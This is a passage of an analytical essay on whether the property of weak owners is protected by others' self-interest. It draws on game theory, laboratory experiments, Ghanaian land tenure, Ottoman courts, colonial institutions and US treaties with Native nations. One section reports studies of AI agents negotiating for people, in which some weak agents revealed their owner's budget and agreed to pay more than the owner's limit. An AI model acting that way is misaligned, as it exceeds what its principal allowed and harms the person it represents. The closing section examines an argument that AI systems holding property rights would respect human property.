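Gowder nonetheless expects legal protection to spread over long periods. Suppose nobles can hold a king to the law without help from the merchants, so the law protects only nobles. If the king then builds a central army, the nobles can no longer resist him alone. They may fail and end up under a dictator, or they may recruit the merchants by offering them legal protection. Here too, the merchants gain protection by becoming useful. Over many such shocks, he argues, laws that serve a broad group should outlast laws that serve a narrow one, because a broad group can defend itself in more situations. He describes the chapter's claims as bold and says they go beyond his evidence.

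Gowder also points out that people can share some rights without losing anything. A person's immunity from police beatings is no weaker because a neighbour has it too. Property is a harder case because, when the law protects a weak owner's title, other owners give up the chance to have the land, even if they lose nothing they already own.

### Robbing the old

Workers may honour old people's claims because they expect to have similar claims when they are old. This life-cycle version of the precedent argument is easy to overstate.

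Suppose each retired person has savings of 50, and there are three workers for every retired person. If the workers seized the savings and split them, each would get about 17. A worker has an 80% chance of living to retirement, and values money in retirement at 70% of money today. Losing 50 in retirement is therefore as bad for her as losing 0.8 × 0.7 × 50 = 28 today. Seizing the savings leaves her worse off if it raises the chance that the next generation will seize hers by more than about 60 percentage points.

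| Workers per retired person | Each worker's gain from seizure | Increase in the risk of later seizure that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | More than 60 points |
| 2 | 25 | More than 89 points |
| 1 | 50 | No increase is enough |

As a population ages, each worker would gain more from a seizure, and the fear of being next deters them less. Workers also have reasons to hold back that don't depend on precedent, because seizure would discourage saving and many would have to support their own parents afterwards.

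Today's children, rather than the old, enforce this arrangement decades later, and they have to treat a generation that robbed its elders differently from one that didn't. Today's workers gain nothing from restraint if the children will rob them in any case, or if the children will respect their savings whatever happened before. The arrangement works only if people believe that later generations will copy what they do, so it gives no protection against a generation that expects to have no successors able to copy it.

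Where that belief holds, the argument can extend beyond old age to anything that might happen to most people, such as illness, widowhood or a missed tax payment. It doesn't extend to ancestry, because white Georgians in 1838, for example, did not expect to become Cherokee.

### Law that has to look just

The historian E. P. Thompson argued that the powerful may obey the law because it makes their power look legitimate, even if they do not fear being next. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which made dozens of offences punishable by death in England, including going armed and disguised into a forest to hunt deer. Thompson, a Marxist, showed at length how Whig politicians and large landowners used the law against people who lived in and around the forests, but he concluded that law also restrained England's rulers. A law that openly favoured them every time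 would have convinced nobody that their power was legitimate, so the courts had to follow their own rules, even when that meant ruling against the powerful.

A completely powerless claimant can benefit when rulers need the courts to look fair, because the verdicts are meant mainly to persuade the rest of the public. If a cottager wins a case against a duke, thousands of other people see that the courts are worth obeying. But rulers need only enough fair verdicts to keep up that impression, and they can most easily allow them where little is at stake. A harsh law can also be properly enacted, as the Black Act was.

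Thompson went on to call the rule of law "an unqualified human good". The legal historian Morton Horwitz objected in a 1977 review, *The Rule of Law: An Unqualified Human Good?* He accepted that law restrains power, but argued that it also stops people from using power to do good. He thought formal equality could make real inequality worse, because shrewd and wealthy people know how to use legal procedures to their advantage.

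Horwitz's objection applies especially to weak owners. Suppose a new law requires every landowner to produce a written deed. The law is general, public and stable, and it takes the land of anyone who holds it only by custom. It doesn't threaten owners with deeds, so neither Weingast's groups nor Hadfield and Weingast's buyers would have a selfish reason to resist it. A general rule can separate weak owners from strong ones as sharply as an openly discriminatory rule can, and it may even help the courts look just.

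### What has to be true of the enforcers

Other people's self-interest can protect a powerless owner only if three conditions hold. There must be enough enforcers that a taker can neither do without them nor buy them all off. The enforcers must expect that they could one day be in the owner's position. And it must be hard for takers to single out the owner by appearance, ancestry or the wording of a rule. When an owner is visibly different, other people's expectation of becoming like him can partly make up for it, as it does for the old. Having many enforcers is not enough to make up for it, because a large majority that feels safe can take part in the robbery.

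In each case, protection depends on what the enforcers believe. Owners who wrongly think a robbery will stop with its first victims have as little reason to prevent it as owners who are right.

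## Laboratory experiments on theft, power and resistance

Economists have paid people to play several of these games. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how much power each player has, so researchers don't have to infer it from who ends up with the property. But the property is usually worth only a few dollars.

### Bystanders who profit from a robbery

Cason and Mui had 378 students in the United States and Australia play Weingast's game, in which a leader's robbery fails only if both potential victims resist. The instructions used neutral wording. Most players earned US$25 to US$40, or A$30 to A$60, for a session of about 50 rounds. The comparison group was 144 people from an earlier experiment.

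In the later rounds, leaders who met new partners each round robbed somebody 92.5% of the time. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds cut this rate to 67.4%. Letting the two potential victims privately signal whether they meant to resist cut it to 75.3%, even with changing partners. Combining signals with a fixed group brought the rate below 45%.

Successful resistance depended mainly on the bystander, the player who got a share of the proceeds. If the bystander didn't signal an intention to resist, the two players resisted together at most 4% of the time, even when the victim did signal. If both signalled, they resisted together 48% to 70% of the time. Richer communication helped more. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when players could write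 whatever they liked.

Helping a victim was risky. Among the eight-round games in which robbery persisted, nine began with only the bystander resisting. In eight of those, the leader robbed that bystander next. When Cason and Mui then shuffled the players' labels every round so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, bystanders' resistance rose from 12.8% to 30.2%. Apparently many bystanders had been willing to help but afraid of retaliation. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that leaders who could see the players' messages used them to choose victims.

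These conditions favored protection by precedent. The two players were interchangeable, so each had perhaps an even chance of being the next victim, far above the roughly 17% that was enough to give a bystander a selfish reason to help in the earlier example. But without communication, leaders still robbed somebody in at least two-thirds of the later rounds. A group that is easy to single out would presumably get less help than these students gave each other. However, the students had no courts, no shared habit of obeying the law, and only a couple of hours to develop substitutes.

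Bystanders probably had motives for resisting besides the fear of being robbed next. Some resisted even when their partners changed every round and resisting lost them money. Cason and Mui suggest that some people dislike seeing a leader profit from robbery enough to pay to stop it. But each session had only nine people, including three leaders, so even these bystanders could expect to meet the same leader again.

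### Owners who can only destroy what they have

Bosman and van Winden (2000), in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*, studied owners who had no potential ally, unlike the victims in Weingast's game. Seventy-eight people, nearly all undergraduates in Amsterdam, worked at a computer task for half an hour. Most earned the maximum of 15 guilders, about $7.50. A random draw then paired them and gave one person in each pair the right to take any share of the other's earnings. The owner could respond only by destroying some or all of those earnings before the transfer.

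A purely selfish owner would not destroy anything, because that would also destroy whatever the taker had left. If takers expected this, they would take nearly everything. In fact they took 58.5% on average, and three of the 39 took nothing. Eight owners destroyed income, and seven of those destroyed all or nearly all of it. The individual results show roughly where owners' tolerance ended:

| Share the taker demanded | Number of pairs | Owners who destroyed income | Taker's average gain, as a share of the owner's income |
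|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 14 | 0 | 32% |
| 65–67% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 70–75% | 13 | 4 | 53% |
| 80–100% | 6 | 4 | 28% |

Takers did best by demanding about two-thirds of the owner's income, though the groups are small. The threat of destruction therefore protected roughly a third of that income. Owners who destroyed income acted out of irritation and contempt, according to their questionnaire answers, and Bosman and van Winden compare them to taxpayers who respond to a high tax by working less. Olson's stationary bandit also has to worry that people will work less, but these owners punished takers after finishing their work, when the punishment could no longer benefit them.

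It is hard to know whether owners would destroy their property with more at stake. An owner who faced an 80% demand gave up 3 guilders, about $1.50, to deny the taker 12. An owner who destroyed a $300,000 house in response to the same demand would give up $60,000. People would be angrier about losing a house, but fewer could afford to act on that anger. Many weak owners also cannot destroy what they own. A retired person can't easily destroy a pension, and bare land is almost impossible for its owner to destroy.

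### When the poorer side can fight

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that poorer or weaker parties often gain ground in a conflict, which he called the paradox of power. He reasoned that they have less to lose by fighting instead of producing.

Suppose two people divide their resources between production and fighting, and split the output in proportion to what each spent on fighting. One starts with 99 and the other with 1. The poor person spends her 1 on fighting, because it would add almost nothing to output. The rich person does best by spending 9 on fighting and using the other 90 for production. The poor person accounts for a tenth of the spending on fighting, so she gets a tenth of the output, which is 9, or nine times what she started with.

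This result depends on how decisive fighting is. If each person's share depends on the fourth power of what they spend, the rich person needs to spend only about 3.3, and the poor person ends up with about 0.8, less than she started with. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) likewise explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side improves its relative position only when fighting is decisive enough.

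*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people that tested the theory. Some people kept the same partner, while others changed partners every round. Most players acted roughly like the selfish people in the model, but they cooperated somewhat more than it predicted, especially with a fixed partner. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) describes these results as support for the paradox. It also describes a later experiment by Lacomba and colleagues, in which inequality grew when the bigger spender was certain to win and shrank when spending only improved the odds.

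The paradox is less comforting for politically weak owners than it sounds. In the example, a unit of resources gives the poor person as much force as it gives the rich one. If she had nothing to fight with, the rich person could take everything using almost no resources. Her gain comes from her own power, and the example shows that a little power can achieve a lot when fighting is indecisive.

Other experiments let players bargain before they fight. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) found that the bargains reflected players' fighting strength. When players chose their own demands, greater inequality in strength made them more likely to fight. When an outside mediator proposed the terms, inequality did not affect how often they fought. Clarke and Sopher gave some pairs equal resources and others a 7-to-3 split. Many players settled even when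 fighting would have paid better on average, partly because they disliked risk and partly, it seems, out of generosity, which most of the formal models leave out.

### Respect for property without enforcement

In these experiments, the experimenter decides who may take from whom. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) let the players decide. They could specialize in producing different goods and trade them, but they could also steal from each other at no cost, and nobody enforced ownership. Only some groups came to respect property. In those groups, people organized themselves, saw that they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and then acted accordingly. Letting players pay for private protection made outcomes worse on average.

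Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration in which students stole boldly from one another while coaxing and scolding each other in a chat room. *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) reports that most players put far less effort into theft when they could exchange messages.

Theft sometimes developed into peaceful exchange. In five of the six sessions described in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, players invented a system of "mutual taking", in which they traded by taking from each other. In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, many players began by trying to take from others, who could resist, though resisting left both sides worse off. Over time they moved to voluntary giving,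 which the instructions hadn't suggested, because their supplies ran short at different times and they could help each other through shortages.

Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that Hume was right in 1740 to call property a convention. But these experiments don't test his later claim that property would not cover creatures too weak to resist, because every player could produce something and steal. A closer test would add a player who owned goods but could not produce, steal or talk, and check whether the others left that player's goods alone.

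The players were also equal under the law. No group could pass a rule that barred one member from owning property, and after the session they all returned to a society that protected their belongings. They may have brought that society's habits into the laboratory. There is some evidence that such habits depend on experience. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* that groups with a history of unenforced property rights later had more trouble building long-distance trade.

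### Stronger and weaker AI agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied what happens when AI agents of unequal ability bargain for buyers and sellers. They had nine language models negotiate over cars, electronics and real estate at realistic prices. When the buyer's agent was strong, sellers with a weak agent took in 7% to 14% less than sellers with a strong one. When the seller's agent was strong, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one.

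These differences in price can mean much larger differences in profit. A dealer who paid $18,000 for a car and sells it for $18,600 instead of $20,000 gets a 7% lower price but loses 70% of the profit. Some weak agents also revealed their owner's budget when a seller asked and then paid more than the list price. The worst of them agreed to pay more than its owner's limit in nearly 12% of cases.

Newer models show a gap too. In the simulated supply chain of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $824 as the buyer against the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $562 as the buyer.

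In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who were given $100 each. No human approved individual deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

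The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants gave the deals made by Opus an average rating of 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A few dollars on a used item may be too little to notice, and people might check more carefully if an agent were selling their house.

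Some agents failed to use their advantages. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents correctly identified what the other side wanted, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. These failures limited what the stronger side could gain, but they offer the weaker side little long-term security because developers are trying to make agents better at bargaining.

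None of these agents could take anything without the other side's agreement. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protected every owner, and the experiments measured how much a weaker party loses under such a rule. The losses could become large for an owner who has to keep trading. An investor who turned over an entire portfolio ten times and lost 10% of its value each time would have about 35% left, though no one had broken a law. An investor who noticed the losses could stop trading or find a better agent.

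## Statistical studies of courts, land tenure and colonial rule

Goldstein and Udry (2008), in *The Profits of Power*, tested directly whether local political power makes a farmer's land safer in Akwapim, in southern Ghana. Farmers there risk the land they live on, rather than the few dollars at stake in an experiment, and how much they risk depends partly on their place in local politics.

A paramount chief formally owns most of the land in Akwapim. The leaders of each matrilineage, a family group that traces descent through women, decide which members farm which plots based on need and influence. A farmer grows maize and cassava on a plot for about two years, then leaves it fallow so the soil can recover. Custom protects growing crops, so farmers almost never lose a plot while cultivating it. They lose plots during the fallow, when other people can claim the land. Soil scientists recommend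 a fallow of six to eight years, but the median was four.

Goldstein and Udry followed about 240 married couples for two years. About 18% of the farmers held a local office, such as lineage head or chief's spokesman. The estimated chance of losing a plot in each year of fallow was:

| Farmer | Land from own lineage | Other land |
|---|---|---|
| Man with an office | 20% | 22% |
| Woman with an office | 24% | 27% |
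| Man without an office | 29% | 35% |
| Woman without an office | 34% | 41% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Goldstein and Udry inferred the risks from how long farmers had held their current plots. At a constant risk of 20% in fallow years, men with an office would have held their lineage plots for about six years on average, but they had held them for 16. Office holders were also about 12 years older than other farmers, so they had had more time to build up a long tenure. Only about five women in the sample held an office.

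The evidence on fallowing doesn't depend on these estimates. Office holders left their land fallow nearly two years longer than other members of the same household did on similar plots nearby. They were richer, but wealth had no detectable effect on fallowing. People who inherited their offices also left land fallow for longer, so the difference didn't arise simply because good farmers won office.

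The most convincing comparison is between plots that the same person farmed. Office holders left land from their own lineage fallow over two years longer than their other plots. Their influence over the lineage's decisions can explain this difference. Skill, patience and wealth can't easily explain it, because they are the same on every plot a person farms.

The effect on harvests is harder to measure. Average yields and profits per hectare were about the same for office holders and everyone else, but farmers tend to rest poor soil for longer, which hides some of the benefit of fallowing. After allowing for this, the estimated gain from an extra year of fallow is roughly 330,000 to 660,000 cedis per hectare, compared with an average profit of about 600,000. *Addressing Unequal Opportunity* (2017), a short account of the research, puts the effect at 20% to 50% of long-run output for most farmers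 without an office.

The owner holds the power in this case, but it comes from standing in a group rather than from force. The weakest farmers still do better than Hume's creatures. Their crops are safe, and Goldstein and Udry point out that lineages move land to members in need, so West Africa has almost no landless rural class. A woman who holds no office can be fairly sure of having some land, though her claim to any particular plot is weak. Contracts also help, since farmers left rented or sharecropped plots fallow about eight months longer than plots borrowed from outside the family.

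### Who wins in court

In seventeenth-century Istanbul, the law openly favoured Muslims. Every judge in the Islamic courts was a Muslim, and Christians and Jews could not testify against one. The judges also owed their jobs to the sultan, which gave them a reason to favour his officials. Kuran and Lustig (2012), in *Judicial Biases in Ottoman Istanbul*, studied 2,282 commercial trials and found results that seem to show the reverse:

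| Plaintiff and defendant | Trials | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim against Christian | 224 | 57.6% |
| Christian against Muslim | 96 | 71.9% |
| Official against subject | 68 | 30.9% |
| Subject against official | 80 | 86.3% |

Kuran and Lustig nonetheless conclude that the courts were biased against Christians and ordinary subjects. People who expect an unfair hearing go to court only when their case is very strong. Suppose 100 Christians have good claims against Muslims, but the judge will accept only the 30 with the best evidence. If all 100 sued, Christians would win 30% of the time. If only those 30 and ten who misjudge their chances sued, Christians would win 75% of the time. The other 60 might settle for less than they are owed or get nothing, and they would never appear in the trial records.

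The number of lawsuits gives this explanation some support. If the city's residents had dealt with one another and sued at random, Christians suing Muslims would have made up 20.5% of trials. They actually made up 4.3%, while Muslims suing Christians made up 10.1%. But fear of bias isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Most suits between Muslims and Christians were about debt, creditors brought nearly all debt cases, and the creditor was usually Muslim.

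The evidence of bias towards officials is thinner. Officials and subjects sued each other about equally often, and Kuran and Lustig had too few cases to prove that subjects were holding back weak claims. Courts can produce the same win rate whether they restrain officials or frighten away all but the strongest claims. The sultan also had a reason to let subjects win, since courts that looked fair helped keep his capital quiet. E. P. Thompson made a similar argument about England.

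Written evidence helped weak and strong litigants alike. Plaintiffs won 60.3% of cases in which neither side produced a document, 83.9% when only the plaintiff had one and 7.2% when only the defendant did. Kuran and Lustig found no significant difference between religions in how much a document helped. However, a contract was of little use against a Muslim unless Muslims had witnessed it, and some Muslims charged to act as witnesses. A Christian could therefore buy protection that the law gave Muslims free, but only with the help of Muslim witnesses.

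The same problem affects research on modern courts. Kuran and Lustig cite a study of American patent disputes in which foreign firms won 80% of their suits against American firms, while American firms suing each other won 64%. The foreign firms had expected hostile juries and apparently sued only when they had excellent cases.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that strong litigants have an advantage even before an impartial judge. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, from "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. An insurer knows the procedure and has specialist lawyers. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent for it and fight those that might set a good one. A woman trying to keep her house has to put that ahead of any precedent that might help her later.

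Later studies give this idea some support. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) studied a century of decisions by American state supreme courts and found that the stronger side had an advantage of only about five percentage points. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?* (He and Su, 2013) found much larger gaps. Government bodies and companies linked to them did best, and farmers did very badly against other litigants.

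Ottoman officials were also repeat players, and they usually lost. This doesn't refute Galanter, because the disputes that reach judgment in Istanbul, Shanghai or the United States are not a random sample. Win rates therefore depend on both how courts treat people and which cases people bring. The advantage Galanter described belongs to the litigant, but weak people can gain some of it by organizing, because a tenants' union goes to court repeatedly even if each tenant goes only once.

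### When legal privilege costs money

Interest rates avoid part of this problem, because lenders set them before anyone decides whether to sue. In *The financial power of the powerless*, Kuran and Rubin (2016) collected records of private loans from Istanbul's court registers for 1602 to 1799 and found an average interest rate of about 19% after inflation. Allowing for differences between the loans, they found that the groups the courts favoured paid more. Men paid 3.4 percentage points more than women, Muslims 1.9 points more than non-Muslims, and elites 2.3 points more than commoners.

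The explanation is a commitment problem. Suppose a lender wants to earn 10% on a loan. The lender can charge 10% to a borrower who is certain to repay, but has to charge nearly 16% to a well-connected borrower who has a 5% chance of keeping the money and getting away with it. The well-connected borrower may sincerely intend to repay but can't prove it. A borrower who can't escape the court makes a more believable promise and so gets a cheaper loan.

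Kuran and Rubin allowed for the size of each loan, its security, any guarantor and the type of lender. They had no direct measure of the borrower's wealth and often didn't know what the money was for, so some of the gap could reflect riskier borrowing. Men could also leave town more easily. In an earlier version of the research, the borrower was a man in 34 of the 35 loan cases with a missing borrower, although women took out about a quarter of the loans. When Kuran and Rubin considered sex, religion and rank together in that version, only the difference between men and women remained statistically clear.

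These cheaper loans are poor evidence that weak people's property was safe. Most of the loans were mortgages, and a woman could borrow cheaply partly because her creditor could count on the court to enforce the debt against her. Her weakness helped her get a cheaper loan by making it easier for the creditor to take her house. This isn't expropriation if she agreed to the terms and the court applied them fairly.

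### Colonial rule and secure property

Rich countries tend to protect property well, which makes studies of whole countries hard to interpret. Secure property could make a country rich, or a rich country could be better able to afford good courts. In 2001, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to separate these explanations using the death rates that European settlers would have faced in different colonies.

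"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001) argues that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and demanded the property protections they had at home. Where disease killed most newcomers, it argues, colonial powers instead built institutions to send wealth back to Europe. If these institutions lasted, and if the old death rates affect today's incomes in no other way, researchers can use those rates to estimate how much secure property contributes to income. The article found a large effect across 64 former colonies.

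Albouy (2012), in a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* that shares its title, objected that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's low rate came from British troops campaigning 1,200 miles away, near Beijing. Soldiers in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at 19 times that rate.

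Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. The original article used campaign rates more often for poor countries with insecure property, which exaggerated the link between settler deaths and insecure property. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for these differences, the link almost disappeared.

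In their reply, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected that Albouy had dropped nearly 60% of their countries, despite plenty of evidence about them from armies, doctors and life insurers. They argued that most campaigns involved little fighting and that Albouy had classified several wrongly. They also showed that capping every death rate at 250 per 1,000 a year restored their result, even in Albouy's smallest sample. The cap is sensible, since a settler would hardly care whether the rate was 300 or 3,000. But it can't correct a rate that is too low because it came from the wrong place, as Hong Kong's did. The link may well be real, but these data aren't good enough to measure its strength.

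Even perfect data would not show whose property was secure. The article measured the risk that a government would expropriate capital, and countries such as the United States and Canada score well on it, although their governments took most of the land of the people who already lived there, often in breach of treaties. The protection went to settlers, who had the numbers and political strength to insist on it, and not to the weakest owners. As evidence about weak owners, the study therefore fits the own-power explanation.

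From 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government made more than 200 Indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, a system of forced labour called the mita. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared neighbouring districts rather than distant countries. She used districts just inside and just outside the area subject to the mita, along a stretch of the boundary where the land and people had previously been similar. Household consumption today is about 25% lower in the districts inside, and stunted growth in children is about six percentage points more common. Because the districts were similar before the mita, it is the most likely cause.

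Land ownership is part of the explanation. The colonial government kept large estates out of the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Estate owners elsewhere had secure property and enough influence to get roads built, which also helped their poorer neighbours. Peasants in the mita area held land as communities. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving these peasants titles they could enforce, and many lost their land.

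The estate owners held the power, and the peasants near them benefited as a side effect. But better roads did not give those peasants secure land, and many worked on estates they did not own. Dell compared districts with large estates to districts that the state had exploited for over two centuries. Neither side of the boundary had a population of smallholders with titles that courts would enforce, which would have made the best comparison.

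## The treaty record of colonized peoples

Countries and districts differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell why property is safer in one than in another. Treaties between the United States and Native American nations reduce this problem because one government bargained for land for more than a century as its power grew, and recorded the terms each time. If owners keep property through their own bargaining power, the terms should have worsened for Native American nations as their bargaining power fell. The comparison isn't perfect, since the government dealt with different nations as it moved west.

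### When buying was cheaper than fighting

In the 1790s the federal government had little money and no real standing army, and it worried that Native nations would side with a European power. A 1790 law barred anyone from buying Native land except under a federal treaty. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for a few intruders, whose settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

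*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models a dispute over land in which each side can negotiate or fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a price that both prefer to war. But that price depends on how each side would do in a war.

Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the nation living on it. A war would cost the settlers 30 and the nation 20, and the winner would keep the land.

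| Settlers' chance of winning | Settlers' expected result from war | Nation's expected result from war | Possible sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | 28 | 60 to 100 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 to 80 |
| 90% | 60 | −14 | 0 to 40 |

In the first row, the settlers would lose by attacking, so the nation can refuse any price below what the land is worth to it. In the last row, the nation would sign a treaty for almost nothing. Nobody fights in any of the three cases, so a treaty doesn't prove that the nation sold willingly. If taxpayers rather than settlers pay for the war, the settlers in the last row expect 90 from fighting and won't offer more than 10.

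Anderson and McChesney also counted treaties and battles. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and the number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War.

The model explains falling prices better than it explains the battles, because even a very weak nation would rather sign a treaty than fight. Anderson and McChesney explain the battles by pointing to the standing army. Settlers had once done much of the fighting themselves or relied on local militias, but a professional army fought at the taxpayers' expense. In a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, they add that the army created a class of soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

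Later evidence gives this explanation little support. In *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022) studied clashes between the army and Native nations from 1869 to 1890. To measure the effect of immigration, they used British recessions, which pushed people to emigrate for reasons unconnected with any tribe. The resulting immigration, combined with railroad access, raised the chance of a conflict by about 46%, while the size of the army had no significant effect. However, the country had a professional army throughout those years, so they couldn't test the effect of switching from militias.

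A commitment problem may explain some of the fighting, since a nation that expected each treaty to be worse than the last had a reason to fight early. The government gave nations good grounds to expect this. According to the Independent Institute, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre, and the government then failed to pay. They went to war in 1862, after a crop failure left them desperate for food.

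### Harsher terms after 1820

To measure how the terms changed, the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitized nearly 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and compared their wording by computer in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). The agreements differed mainly in how harsh their terms were for giving up land and resources.

In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes, which gave the House of Representatives more say in later agreements. Terms hardly changed around then, though they should have if procedure mattered. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, a short account of the research, Spirling puts the turning point in the 1820s, when an increasingly strong government began to demand more from weakening tribes. He concludes that specific institutions make little difference to a weaker party that faces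 overwhelming power.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The 1871 change affected which American politicians approved an agreement, but neither procedure gave a tribe a veto or an independent court that could enforce its treaty. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a rule that bound the government would have helped.

The prices the government paid for tribal land fit the same pattern. They averaged about ten cents an acre in the central and northern Great Plains, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Treaties*, while the government charged buyers of public land at least $1.25 an acre from 1820. Surveys and sales account for some of that difference, but hardly all of it. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a master's thesis that Anderson supervised, concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

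Canada paid similarly little without a comparable series of wars, possibly because it could wait and knew that settlers were coming. In 1871 the Swampy Crees and Chippewas gave up 52,400 square miles in return for a reserve, a school, farm tools, $3 per person and a further $3 per person each year.

All this evidence is hard to interpret because power and land values moved together. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which made the land more valuable and Native nations less able to defend it. Land was more likely to pass to the government in a given decade if settlers had moved into the neighbouring county. An owner with secure title would normally get a better price when more buyers lived nearby. Native nations got worse terms, which suggests that they couldn't hold out.

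### Votes, squatters and courts

Squatters helped to shift power away from the nations that held land under treaties. It was illegal to settle on land that the government had not yet sold, and from 1807 the army could remove squatters, but the government rarely used this power. As their numbers grew, squatters gained political influence, and Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied, temporarily in 1830 and permanently in 1841. Murtazashvili calls the result a "selective enforcement property regime". Settlers got titles despite having broken the law, even as the nations lost their treaty land.

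The Supreme Court also weakened the nations' position. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), it described them as rightful occupants of their land but said they could sell it only to the federal government, so they could not hold out for a better offer from another buyer. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation", so they could not sue Georgia in the Supreme Court as a foreign state. They won the following year in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but nobody enforced the ruling.

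Some treaties never took effect. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties because some of the reserved land contained minerals. One of them, John Weller, argued, perhaps exaggerating, that once miners wanted that land "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret. The nations, which unlike the miners could not vote, lost the land without compensation.

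### Was Cherokee removal irrational?

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, reads this history differently. He argues that AI systems with property rights would respect human property because taking it would endanger the whole system of property rights. In episode 48 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he says that conquerors have rarely taken all of a conquered people's property, and that Andrew Jackson's Indian removal policy was not in the country's interest.

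Assadi contrasts Jackson with Jefferson, who wanted Native nations to take up intensive farming. In Assadi's account, they would then need perhaps a tenth of their land and could sell the rest, under some pressure. He thinks the policy was working with the Cherokee until settlers invaded their land and Jackson abandoned the deal. He argues that by breaking its promises, the government gave nations farther west every reason to fight to the death.

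The Cherokee had done what Jefferson asked. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most households grew more food than they needed. The Cherokee also had a written constitution, a newspaper, mills and roads. But according to *Cherokee Removal*, this progress made Georgia's settlers and leaders more determined to remove them, because it suggested that they would stay for good. Olson's ruler would have taxed such productive farmers, but the settlers wanted the land itself, and planters could put enslaved people to work on it.

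Removal could be a bad bargain for American taxpayers and still be rational, because it could greatly benefit the people who got the land. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The Price of Cherokee Removal*, estimate that taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social cost of Cherokee removal. The largest loss to the Cherokee was the value of land for which they received no compensation. Removing the Cherokee and other nations cost more than 40 times the original estimate, according to Bunk, but it also opened land for the cotton boom that made many planters rich. Jackson also had strategic aims, saying in a speech reproduced in Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal* that removal would strengthen the southwestern frontier against invasion.

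The penalty Assadi expects for breaking promises was also limited. The Pawnee, Omaha and other nations sold most of their land in eastern Nebraska and southeastern Dakota in the 1850s, although they knew what had happened to the eastern nations, some of whom the government had moved onto the Plains. They signed because they seldom had a real alternative. The increase in battles gives Assadi's argument some support, since distrust must have made some nations more willing to fight. But other people's fear of being next protects an owner only if they can act on it.

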